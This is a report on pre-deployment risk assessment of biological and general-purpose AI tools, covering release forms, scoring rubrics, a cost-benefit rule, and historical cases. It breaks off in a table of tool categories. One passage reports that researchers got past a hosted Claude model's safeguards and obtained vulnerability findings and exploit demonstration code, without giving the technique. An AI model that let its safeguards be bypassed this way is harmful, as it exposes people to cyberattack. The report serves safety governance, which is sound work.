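# Pre-deployment risk assessment of biological and other high-impact AI systems with structured rubrics

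## What is a pre-deployment risk assessment?

A pre-deployment risk assessment is a judgement of the harm an AI system could help people do, made before anyone outside the developer can use it. The developer may do the assessment itself or bring in an outside body. AI companies run such assessments for several kinds of severe harm, including cyberattacks. Biology is a hard case because useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. A model that helps vaccine researchers understand a new virus could also help somebody make the virus more dangerous, as Carter and Butchello point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit.

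The assessor has three questions to answer, and the first is what the system can do. Most of what a biology model can do would not help someone trying to cause harm. The assessor looks for the capabilities that would, called misuse-relevant capabilities, and then asks how much they add to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and older software. That addition is the marginal risk of the release. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* starts from a baseline in which thousands of people already have the relevant laboratory skills and don't need AI.

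Assessors next consider who could use the system to cause harm. A tool that only a specialist can run poses a different problem from one that takes requests in plain English. Testers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with the AI system than with the other resources they have. Uplift varies with the person, and help that greatly improves a beginner's chances of success might only save an expert a few hours. Carter and Butchello want assessors to know what kinds of adversary exist, what those adversaries can do and what else they would use alongside the tool, but acknowledge that many developers have no access to this expertise.

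Finally, assessors consider the obstacles to misuse. Developers can add safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and checks on users. Other obstacles lie outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers request, and laboratory work takes practical skill that written instructions rarely capture.

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI systems, counts risk assessments separately from risk-related evaluations in its survey *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. A risk-related evaluation tests whether the model can perform some worrying task. A risk assessment is the formal process before the release decision, and it may include working through who might attack and how, writing a risk analysis, or consulting biosecurity experts. A developer can do either without the other. Large AI companies usually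 publish the results at release in a model report, also called a system card.

### Two classes of AI system

A biological tool is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins or genomes. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of tasks, including biology. ChatGPT runs on one, and a student might ask it why the yeast in a school experiment didn't grow.

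Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that the two classes add to the danger in different ways. Large language models, the main kind of general-purpose model, spread existing knowledge. This makes people in general slightly more able to cause biological harm, so more of them can do so, but it barely increases the harm that the most capable could cause. Tools that design new proteins or organisms help the few people who are already most capable, and so may increase the maximum possible harm. Sandbrink worried that the two together would let more people cause this greater harm. His account is rough and not based on measurements, and in 2023 he thought the risks from design tools were still mostly in the future.

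Testers can ask a chatbot dangerous questions and check the answers against what experts already know. Doing the equivalent with a biological tool, Halstead notes, could mean creating dangerous knowledge that nobody had before, and then running risky experiments to check it. A handful of rich companies build the leading general-purpose models, while many research groups in many countries build biological tools, and most of them share their work openly as a matter of scientific principle. Computing power predicts the abilities of language models fairly well, but Halstead treats its value for biological tools as an open question, so assessors can't depend on it to decide which of those tools deserve attention.

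Some models seem to belong to both classes. Sandbrink sorted them by what they handle, so a model built like a language model but trained on genetic sequences, and producing them, counts as a biological tool. He also expected the line between the classes to blur, and it has begun to. Novices used to be able to do little with biological tools, because using one took both programming skill and scientific knowledge. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reports that AI coding agents, which write and run programs on request, have matured in ways that lower the barriers to computational biology. It is therefore a mistake to rate a biological tool on the assumption that only programmers will use it.

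### Forms of release

"Release" covers a range of arrangements that differ in how much the developer can take back afterwards. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Five forms of release matter most for assessing risk, and they range roughly from the easiest to reverse to the hardest.

A model is first used internally, when only the developer's staff can run it and outsiders may not know it exists. The developer can alter or delete it at will.

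In a trusted-tester release, the developer gives a few chosen outsiders access, often to look for faults before a wider launch. If something goes wrong, the developer only has to revoke access for those few people. OpenAI took a similar approach in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It released four versions of increasing size over nine months while its researchers and outside partners studied the possible harms.

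Managed access opens the model to any user who passes a check, with stricter checks for riskier tools. For a low-risk tool, Carter and Butchello suggest little more than a confirmed email address and an institutional affiliation. For the riskiest tools, they suggest having someone verify the user's project.

Hosted access means that the model stays on the developer's servers and users send it requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The developer keeps control of the model and can watch for odd patterns of use, add filters later, or switch the service off. Many hosted services are open to anyone, so the developer has far more users to monitor than under managed access.

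The last form of release is open weights, where the developer publishes the numbers a model has learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, modify it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. The developer cannot recall the copies, which is a major reason to assess the model's risks early.

Some developers release one model, or one family of models, in several of these forms, which carry different risks. According to Carter and Butchello, Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 through a hosted service, and lets academic and other non-commercial users download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and gives away a smaller version for academic research.

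The order also has exceptions. Managed access is easy to reverse only while the model stays on the developer's servers. Once verified users download the weights, Solaiman warns, the developer cannot fully monitor whether they share them. Weights can also leak from a hosted service, as those of the image generator Stable Diffusion did within 12 days when Stability AI first offered it that way. And if a developer withholds the weights but publishes the code and training data, a competent user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model.

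Reversibility is also separate from reach. Running a downloaded model takes skill and hardware, but a well-designed hosted service can let people with neither use the same model. Carter and Butchello count that as a benefit, because more scientists can use the tool. Hosting can also increase the number of people who could misuse the model, even as it gives the developer better control over them.

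A risk assessment applies only to the form of release the assessor considered. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations have largely focused on the standard public version of a model. They have less consistently covered special programmes for trusted users, which may change the biological risk considerably.

### Benchmark, rubric, threshold, decision

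People often use these four words interchangeably. To show how they differ, suppose a university group has built EnzymeDraft, a model that designs enzymes for cold-water washing powder, and wants to publish it.

A benchmark is a set of test questions. The group gives EnzymeDraft 500 design problems with known answers, drawn from many protein families, and the model solves 410 of them, or 82%. This score measures how well the model designs proteins, but on its own it doesn't show how dangerous the model is. A benchmark built for ordinary science can still help assess danger. For example, Evo 2's developers adapted an existing protein benchmark for their biosecurity evaluation of the model, which is a large model of genomes.

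A high score also does not show that a model is fit for use. *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission, found that celebrated models such as AlphaFold and Evo 2 had never had an integrated assessment of their readiness for clinical, regulatory or industrial work.

A structured rubric is a fixed list of criteria with described score levels, which assessors apply in the same way to every case. One criterion for EnzymeDraft might be how far its skill extends beyond a single family of proteins:

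| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 | Works on one family of proteins |
| 1 | Works on closely related families |
| 2 | Works on many families, on computer evidence alone |
| 3 | Works on many families, and laboratory tests confirm it |

EnzymeDraft gets a 2, based on its benchmark result and the fact that nobody has yet made the enzymes and tested them. The score would stay at 2 even if the group improved the model until it solved 95% of the problems, but it would rise to 3 if a laboratory confirmed the existing designs, with no change in the benchmark result. Breadth is reasonable to rate because Carter and Butchello list it among the factors that can push a tool into a higher risk level, along with new experimental data and the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature. A real rubric has many more criteria than this one. The leading example for biological tools is the Global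 Risk Index, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe.

A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk that triggers a specified response. Before testing began, the group wrote down that any model scoring 2 or more for breadth would go to an outside biosecurity expert, and that its weights would stay private until the expert had reported. The timing matters because a team that has already seen its model's score can set the threshold just above it.

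Somebody then has to decide whether and how to release the tool. The expert reports that EnzymeDraft is broad but would be of little use to an attacker, and places it at the second-lowest of Carter and Butchello's four risk levels. Under their framework, everyone could use such a tool through a hosted service, but only identifiable, legitimate users could get the full model. Given the same score and expert report, the group could follow that advice or keep the weights private for another year because it lacks the staff to check who is asking for them. The decision depends on how the people in charge weigh the remaining risk against the value of the tool and the effort of controlling it.

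### Where the practice comes from

Biologists were debating dangerous knowledge long before AI became a concern. They use the term "dual use" for research that serves both good and harmful ends. In 2004, a report from the US National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved extra scrutiny. US policy later adopted the category of "dual-use research of concern" for work that others could directly misapply to threaten public health on a broad scale. Much of the oversight relied on lists of named pathogens, which made the rules easy to follow but missed anything new. Over time, experts came to prefer asking what an experiment would make possible.

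Pre-deployment risk assessment entered AI policy in 2023. That June, Sandbrink argued for mandatory evaluation of powerful language models before release. In October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed federal agencies to develop standardised evaluations of AI systems, with biological capabilities among the priorities. It also required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ computing operations. Halstead, writing while the order was in force, knew of only three models that appeared to exceed this threshold. The Trump administration revoked the order, including the reporting requirement, in January 2025.

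The scientific work continued with a 2025 National Academies report, which took up questions that the order had raised. The committee set out to assess how much AI-enabled biological tools add to the risk that already exists. It called this difference ∆AI, which is the same idea as marginal risk.

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues made the link between the two traditions explicit in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (*PLOS Computational Biology*). They want evaluators to test for capabilities rather than rely on pathogen lists, starting with capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic in people, animals or plants. Evaluators don't have time to test for every conceivable accident or crime, and a transmissible disease, unlike a toxin, can spread beyond those first exposed. Evaluators should run the tests before release, while the developer can still restrict or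 change the model, and each result should be tied to a threshold and a response chosen in advance.

Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that this priority has a drawback. Their approach puts rare, large-scale harms first, whereas ordinary laboratory safety pays most attention to common, fairly small accidents. A model could pass such an assessment and still be useful for smaller-scale harm. The approach is still a sensible place to begin, because there are few evaluators and very many models.

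### The size of the field

*Biological AI models* (2026), published in August by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, announced a dataset of 480 models. Ruiz Serra and colleagues compiled it for their study by taking 383 models from a database kept by Epoch AI and adding 97 from five review articles. Epoch AI's database only includes models trained directly on biological data, including sequences, molecular structures, measured properties of molecules and data on cells. The database favours influential models, so the total number of models to assess is higher than 480.

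Even for these prominent models, outsiders often cannot tell what the developer has released. Ruiz Serra and colleagues found no disclosure about either the weights or the training code for 47.3% of the 383 models. Only 15.1% had both unrestricted weights and open-source training code.

Epoch AI's newer survey is broader and more useful for judging how common assessment is. It covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including general-purpose ones. About 30 of them (2.5%) have a documented risk assessment, and 60% of those are the most advanced language models, which leaves roughly a dozen others. The exact figure is uncertain because some developers may have assessed their models without writing it up, and because a language model extracted most of the data from the papers and no human checked what it recorded about risk assessments. But errors of that kind could not account for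 such a wide gap between the number of models with and without assessments.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks, but it does not cover risk assessment by developers of biological AI tools.

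## Is it easier to prevent harm before release than to withdraw a tool afterwards?

Developers who assess biological tools before release mostly do so voluntarily, and the work takes time and money. The usual argument for assessing them anyway is that stopping a dangerous release is easier than undoing one. The argument has four premises: nobody can recall the copies of a tool, users come to depend on it, knowledge spreads, and harm may come before anyone detects it. How far each premise holds depends on whether the developer has published the weights or kept the model on its own servers.

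### Where the premises hold

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies other people have made, as Zakaria notes in *Global Risk Index* (2026), a presentation on RAND Europe's ratings of biological tools. Publishing the weights can also undo a developer's own precautions. The developers of Evo, the genome model that preceded Evo 2, kept viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and then published the weights. Within weeks, other scientists had trained the model further on viruses that infect people, as Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues recount in *AI and biosecurity* (2024). Those viruses came from a harmless family, but anyone with worse intentions could have taken the same step. If a developer offers only hosted access, it can still withdraw the tool unless somebody leaks or steals the weights.

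Users can come to depend on both hosted and downloadable tools, but this dependence hinders withdrawal mainly when the tool is hosted. Switching off a hosted model interrupts everyone's work at once, which gives the developer a strong reason to hesitate. People who have downloaded a model can keep using it after the developer withdraws it, so withdrawal disrupts their work little and also achieves little. Dependence would be more of an obstacle for a government that tried to ban a popular open tool outright. For example, 43% of websites run on the open-source program WordPress, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group that cited the figure while arguing for openness (CDT, 2024).

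A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but not the designs it has already produced for users or the scientific paper that explains how to build another. This matters more in biology than in most fields because a single design could be all that someone misusing the model wanted.

Misuse of open weights is more likely to cause harm before it is detected, because the developer cannot see what people do with their copies and may learn of misuse only from its results. The developer of a hosted tool can review requests and might spot a misuser months before they have anything physical. The developer might also miss them, since an attacker's request can look just like a vaccine researcher's.

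All four premises therefore hold to some degree for open weights. For hosted access, dependence on the tool is a real obstacle to withdrawal, and the spread of knowledge is a partial one. Whether the other two premises hold depends on how well the developer guards the weights and monitors the service.

### A rule for deciding

We can calculate when it is worth assessing a tool before release. Let p be the probability that the tool has a serious hazard, and H the harm the hazard would cause if nobody intervened. If the developer releases the tool without assessing it, someone notices the hazard in use with probability e, and withdrawing the tool then averts a share r of the harm. The expected harm is therefore p·H·(1 − r·e).

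If the developer assesses the tool before release, they find the hazard with probability d and then hold the tool back or fix it. This removes a share d of the expected harm, so the gain from assessing is p·d·H·(1 − r·e).

Against this stand three costs. Delay costs t·B, the length of the wait times the benefit lost in each unit of time. The assessment itself costs C. And if the tool is safe, which has probability 1 − p, the assessment may still flag it as dangerous, with probability f and at a cost of K. Assessing first pays when:

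p·d·H·(1 − r·e) > t·B + C + (1 − p)·f·K

The numbers below are invented, and the units of harm and benefit are arbitrary.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of a serious hazard | 0.02 |
| d | Chance the assessment finds it | 0.5 |
| H | Harm if nobody steps in | 10,000 |
| e | Chance someone notices the hazard in use | 0.8 |
| r | Share of harm that withdrawal averts | 0.9 hosted, 0.05 open weights |
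| t·B | Benefit lost to delay | 40 |
| C | Cost of assessing | 5 |
| f | False-alarm rate | 0.05 |
| K | Cost of a false alarm | 200 |

Assessing first costs 40 + 5 + 9.8 = 54.8 for either form of release. If withdrawal were impossible, the gain would be 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 100. For the hosted model, withdrawal would prevent 72 of that harm anyway, so assessing first adds only 28, which is less than it costs. For open weights, withdrawal would prevent only 4, so assessing first adds 96 and the developer should do it. The r for open weights is slightly above zero because a website can stop offering the download, which slows the spread of new copies.

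The answer for the hosted model is sensitive to the assumptions. Assessing first becomes the better choice if withdrawal averts less than about 57% of the harm, if the developer has less than an even chance of noticing the hazard, or if a faster assessment brings the cost of delay below about 13. An r of 0.9 is generous for a biological tool, because users keep their designs after withdrawal. With an r of 0.5, the gain from assessing first rises to 60, which is enough to justify the delay. The answer for open weights is less sensitive and would hold even if the cost of delay doubled.

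The result also depends heavily on p, the chance of a serious hazard. In this example, assessing first is worthwhile for open weights once p exceeds about 1.1%, and for the hosted model once it exceeds about 3.9%. For most biological tools, p is probably well below both thresholds. If p is 0.1%, the gain for open weights is 4.8, which is less than the cost of the assessment. A full assessment of every protein model is therefore not justified, and a sensible developer would start with a quick screening to decide whether a tool needs one.

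H should include only the harm that this release adds, so it may be close to zero if an equally capable tool is already public. The rule also treats the assessment and later detection as independent, but assessors may find the same obvious hazards that somebody would soon notice in use, which would make the gain smaller than the formula suggests. Finally, the rule leaves out the disruption that withdrawal causes to users, and counting it would strengthen the case for assessing first.

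### The value of keeping options open

Economists worked out the underlying logic in the 1970s while thinking about wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, wanted cost-benefit analysis to account properly for irreversible decisions. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later set out the model in its simplest form.

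A planner has a tract of land and two periods in which to preserve or develop it. Development is permanent. The planner learns what the land will be worth in the second period, preserved or developed, only when that period starts. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in each period, 0 means preserved land, 1 means developed land, and θ stands for the facts unknown in the first period. Developing now is worth B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)], where E is the average over the possible values of θ. Preserving now is worth B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}], because the planner can wait for the facts and then pick the better use.

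Many analysts, Fisher among them by his own admission, had instead replaced the uncertain future with its average and then chosen. That undervalues preservation by the amount:

E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

This difference is the option value, which some economists call quasi-option value. It is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts does at least as well on average as someone who chooses before. It doesn't depend on risk aversion.

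Publishing a model's weights is like developing the land. Suppose a tool has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of being dangerous. Having its weights public next year is worth 100 if it is harmless and −500 if it is dangerous, an average of 40. Publishing this year adds 30, and keeping the weights private is worth nothing. A developer who compares only the averages gets 70 from publishing now and 40 from publishing next year, and so publishes now. But a developer who will know by next year whether the tool is dangerous can expect 0.9 × 100 = 90 from waiting, and should wait. The option value is 90 − 40 = 50. If publishing this year added 60 instead of 30, publishing now would be worth 100, more than the 90 from waiting.

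Fisher stresses that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns something by waiting. If a developer withholds a model's weights for a year without testing the model, and nobody else learns more about the risk, the developer gives up the early benefits of release and gains nothing. In the option-value model, information arrives over time whatever the planner does, but some facts about an AI tool emerge only when people use it. Hosted access is therefore attractive, because it lets the developer learn from use, gain some of the early benefits and still decide about the weights later.

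### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, was much less confident that people would learn about a technology's harms in time to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

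Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the problems are obvious, but changing the car means changing many other things that have developed around it.

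Collingridge thought that attempts to predict a new technology's effects were doomed, so he did not offer the dilemma as an argument for careful assessment before release. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling add that he wanted society to avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps. By that standard, publishing the weights of a powerful new tool is a bad decision even if the assessment found nothing wrong, while hosted access is a good one.

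Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without roughly predicting how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge said people couldn't make such predictions. Croy thinks most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Forecasters in 1990 could predict far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could about the petrol car.

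Croy seems right about this, and the point also applies to biological tools. An assessor looking at the tenth protein model of a familiar type can draw on evidence from the earlier ones, so d may be fairly high. For the first tool of a new type, d may be very low, and an assessment that finds no problems is then weak evidence that the tool is safe. The developer of such a tool therefore has more reason to keep to a form of release it can reverse.

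### The withdrawal of two hosted models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

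The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that the company gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tested could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, this bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government's letter did not describe its concern in enough detail to allow a comparison.

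Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

This was a clear test of whether a developer can withdraw a hosted model, and Anthropic began removing access on the day the letter came. A similar letter could not have removed access to open weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help with such models, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

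The episode is less encouraging about how disruptive withdrawal can be. Anthropic objected that one narrow finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that American developers can lose their flagship products with little warning. The decision rule accounts for the harm from false alarms in an assessment but omits the harm from mistaken withdrawals, which was large in this case if Anthropic's account is correct.

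There is also no evidence that the withdrawal averted any harm, so the case doesn't help estimate r. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the government struggled to sustain the restriction because comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. The same problem would make blocking a model before release less effective.

Assessment before release hadn't prevented the dispute. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total. Everyone expected someone to find narrow ways around them, but the industry and the government hadn't agreed how serious a bypass had to be before anyone should act. Anthropic has since proposed a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, in the form of a structured rubric with four criteria: how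 far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score low on the first criterion.

In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published its framework for advanced models, so it was unclear even which models the framework covered.

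### The late withdrawal of Vioxx

People don't always withdraw a harmful product promptly, even when they can. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In June 2000, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received the results of a trial in which 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. The early interpretation was that naproxen protected the heart. The label carried a warning about heart attacks and strokes from April 2002. In September 2004, a second trial, which compared Vioxx with a placebo, found a higher risk after 18 months of treatment, and Merck withdrew the drug that month. These dates come from *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, which reconstructs the case.

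More than four years passed between the first trial result and Vioxx's withdrawal. During that time, scientists urged the FDA to ask for further safety trials, but it did not, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Merck itself made the final decision to withdraw the drug, as the FDA confirmed at the time. About two million people were taking it when it went off sale, as KFF Health News reported in *Recall of Merck Arthritis Drug Vioxx Recall Leads to New Questions*.

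Estimates of the harm differ widely. The second trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data* gives a figure of 1.3 million extra cases, which is that rate multiplied by the 80 million people who took Vioxx. This is probably too high, since it assumes that everyone who took the drug ran the same risk as patients who took it for many months. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* attributes to Graham and colleagues an estimate of up to 120,000 cases in the United States alone, of which 40,000 to 60,000 were fatal.

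Withdrawing Vioxx was physically easy, because patients needed new prescriptions to keep taking it. In that respect it resembled a hosted model more than open weights. The safety signal was also noticed early, but people spent years arguing about what it meant, while the company best placed to act had $2.5 billion a year in sales to lose. A hosted developer could be in a similar position, and setting r to 0.9 in the worked example means assuming that it would act quickly anyway.

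Vioxx is also a problem for supporters of assessment, because the drug had gone through clinical trials before approval. Those trials largely excluded patients with heart disease, who were a large share of the people who would use it. In Western Australia in 2000, 68.8% of older patients with prescriptions for arthritis medicines also had prescriptions for heart medicines, according to *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data*. Trials that included more of these patients might have revealed the problem sooner. An AI assessment can fail in the same way if the testers are unlike the people who will use or misuse the tool.

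The comparison with Vioxx is imperfect, and most of the differences make withdrawal look less effective for AI than for drugs. Someone misusing an AI tool would try to hide the harm, which patients taking Vioxx did not. Heart attacks also accumulate case by case, so regulators can find a trend, but a single engineered outbreak could do most of its damage before anyone traced it to a tool.

### Objections to assessing first

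If the release of a tool that speeds up vaccine design is delayed, people may die of diseases it would have helped treat. Bloomfield and colleagues want mandatory evaluation before release, but they keep their proposal narrow because of this risk. They would start with models trained on very large amounts of biological data using more than about 10²⁶ computing operations, along with smaller models trained on especially sensitive data. Reviews would be fast and would start from a presumption in favour of openness. They think that trying to control a much wider range of AI research would do more harm than good.

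The worked example supports their point about speed. If a quick review cut the cost of delay from 40 to 10, total costs would fall to 24.8, and assessing first would be the better choice even for the hosted model. The developer can also let scientists use a hosted version while it assesses whether to publish the weights, so only part of the benefit is delayed.

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open-weight models that President Biden's executive order had called for. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time, but didn't rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to monitor the marginal risks of open models and prepare to act if those risks grew. During the consultation, CDT had argued that openness lets more people study models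 in depth, improve them and build on them.

Under the NTIA's advice, the government could still restrict future models, but it could do nothing about any model whose weights came out while it was monitoring. That was reasonable if the models of the time were not very dangerous, as the NTIA believed. Models have changed a lot since 2024, so the NTIA's reading of the evidence is now out of date.

Another objection is that some risks appear only in use. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data* reports that around 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious effects that trials had missed. Drug trials are far longer than any AI assessment, so this is a good reason to think that d is low. But it does little to justify publishing weights without an assessment, because a hazard that appears only in use is hardest to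 deal with when the developer can neither see the use nor stop it.

Monitoring can also fail. More than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported, according to the same study. A regulator can identify a hazard from a small fraction of cases, so e may be higher than 0.1. Still, a developer who assumes e is 0.8 should be able to explain how it would detect harm.

The last objection is that release need not be a single decision. A developer could widen access in stages and check for problems at each one. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, though not by choice. On 26 June 2026 it gave the model to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and on 8 July news came that the government had cleared a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) objects that the government acted without clear authority from Congress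 and almost entirely in secret. This objection concerns who controls the stages, and a developer could stage a release on its own initiative.

Staged release is better than a single gate as long as each stage is reversible and someone examines the evidence before the next. It can miss misuse, because trusted partners are chosen to be the people least likely to misuse a model. It also doesn't remove the need for an assessment before the weights are published, because publication can't be reversed. But it can improve that assessment. If a period of hosted use raised the chance of finding a hazard from 0.5 to 0.7, the gain from assessing before publishing the weights would rise from 96 to about 134.

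## How does a rubric rate a biological AI tool?

In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, advised the UK government to start with something simpler than testing every biological tool the way large AI companies test their chatbots before release. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues proposed that experts judge what each kind of tool can do by reading the scientific literature and consulting people in the field. Without a structured rubric, two experts could reach different verdicts on the same paper because they were asking different questions.

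### The case for expert review over testing

Biological AI tools are so varied that no single test covers many of them. A test of whether a tool can design a harmful protein doesn't work on a tool that assembles genomes. Testers also need the skill to use each tool well, whereas anyone can type a question into a chatbot.

Smith and colleagues doubted that the government could identify the riskiest tools and test only those, because so many groups build biological AI tools and computing power is an unreliable guide to risk. AlphaFold 2, for example, took about 3 × 10²¹ computing operations to train, 3% of the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order.

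Experts also lacked good threat models, which describe who might attack, how, and where they would get stuck. One tool might improve a design while another reduces the laboratory testing an attacker has to do, and nobody knew which step held attackers back the most. The answer could also depend on the attacker, since a small group might gain most from a tool that makes a known method cheaper, while a well-funded programme might gain most from one that designs something new.

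A literature review takes fewer resources than a test, so experts can cover many kinds of tool without first guessing which are dangerous. Smith and colleagues expected the reviews to show where tests were worth doing. If reviewers flagged a kind of tool as high-risk and the literature didn't settle the matter, specialists could red-team tools of that kind, which means trying to get harmful results from them. Their findings could then become automated tests for later models. But Smith and colleagues wanted no more testing than a decision required, because tests can be dangerous. To check whether a tool helps with a step towards a weapon, a tester has to write out that step as a task, which could leak.

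*How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools*, a companion paper by the same team, recommends that the UK's AI Safety Institute run periodic structured reviews. Halstead also supports repeated reviews of the literature.

This approach is limited because reviewers can only judge what somebody has noticed and written down. If the developers of a protein model never checked how well it handles viruses, a reviewer can't find out from their paper. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024), written for the US AI Safety Institute, therefore recommended using reviews to choose which models to test. It argued that a standard set of tests would ultimately be necessary, but Smith and colleagues were unsure that tests would be worth their cost and risk.

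The main evidence on the Johns Hopkins side comes from the protein model ESM3. Its developers trained one version without sequences resembling viral proteins of possible concern, then compared it with another version on an existing benchmark that measures how well a model predicts the effects of mutations on proteins. The version trained without those sequences did worse on viral proteins, but leaving them out did not unduly harm its performance on other proteins. The laboratory data already existed in a public collection of 217 such datasets, so nobody had to run a risky experiment.

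This weakens the objection about cost and danger, but mainly for models that work with proteins or genomes. The same data can't be used to test software that plans experiments. Developers also have no reason to benchmark a capability that only an attacker would want, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security acknowledged, so reused benchmarks won't cover some of the worst capabilities. CLTR was right to put reviews first for the field as a whole, but cheap tests of protein and genome models can follow soon after.

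### Choosing which models to review

Even a review takes experts' time, and there are far more models than reviewers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggested concentrating on models that their developers claim have a capability of concern, that were trained on highly sensitive biological data, or that took more than 10²³ computing operations to train.

A developer's claims are easy to check because they usually appear in the paper, but relying on them may let careless developers escape the scrutiny that candid ones attract. Training data is a better guide to what a model might be able to do, but outsiders often can't see it. The Johns Hopkins response called on the government to develop methods for detecting sensitive data in training sets. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide on its own, since AlphaFold 2 would fall far below the threshold. The Johns Hopkins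 response also predicted that the right threshold would change as chips and algorithms improved.

A model that doesn't meet one criterion may still meet another. For example, a small model trained on sensitive data meets the data criterion even though it used little computing power. A dangerous model meets none of the criteria if it is small, was trained on ordinary data, and has a dangerous capability that nobody has mentioned. An expert in the field might still spot such a model, which is a reason not to apply the criteria mechanically.

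The same response objected to the word "novel" in the US government's definition, which covered models that help to analyse, predict or generate novel biological sequences, structures or functions. All such models learn from existing biology, and it is hard to say when a design counts as new. Rubric writers face the same problem. For example, an assessor can apply Carter and Butchello's criterion about designs unlike anything in nature only if the rubric specifies how different a design has to be.

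### How the Global Risk Index works

RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research organisation RAND, worked with CLTR to put the review approach into practice. According to Zakaria, their Global Risk Index aimed to describe the most advanced biological tools and to develop a repeatable way of assessing their risks. The ratings help to decide which tools need deeper assessment, including tests, so a bad rating is not a final judgement of a tool's risk.

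The team began by dividing biological tools into eight categories.

| Category | What the tools do, in general terms |
|---|---|
| Viral vector design | Design modified viruses that carry genes into cells, as in gene therapy |
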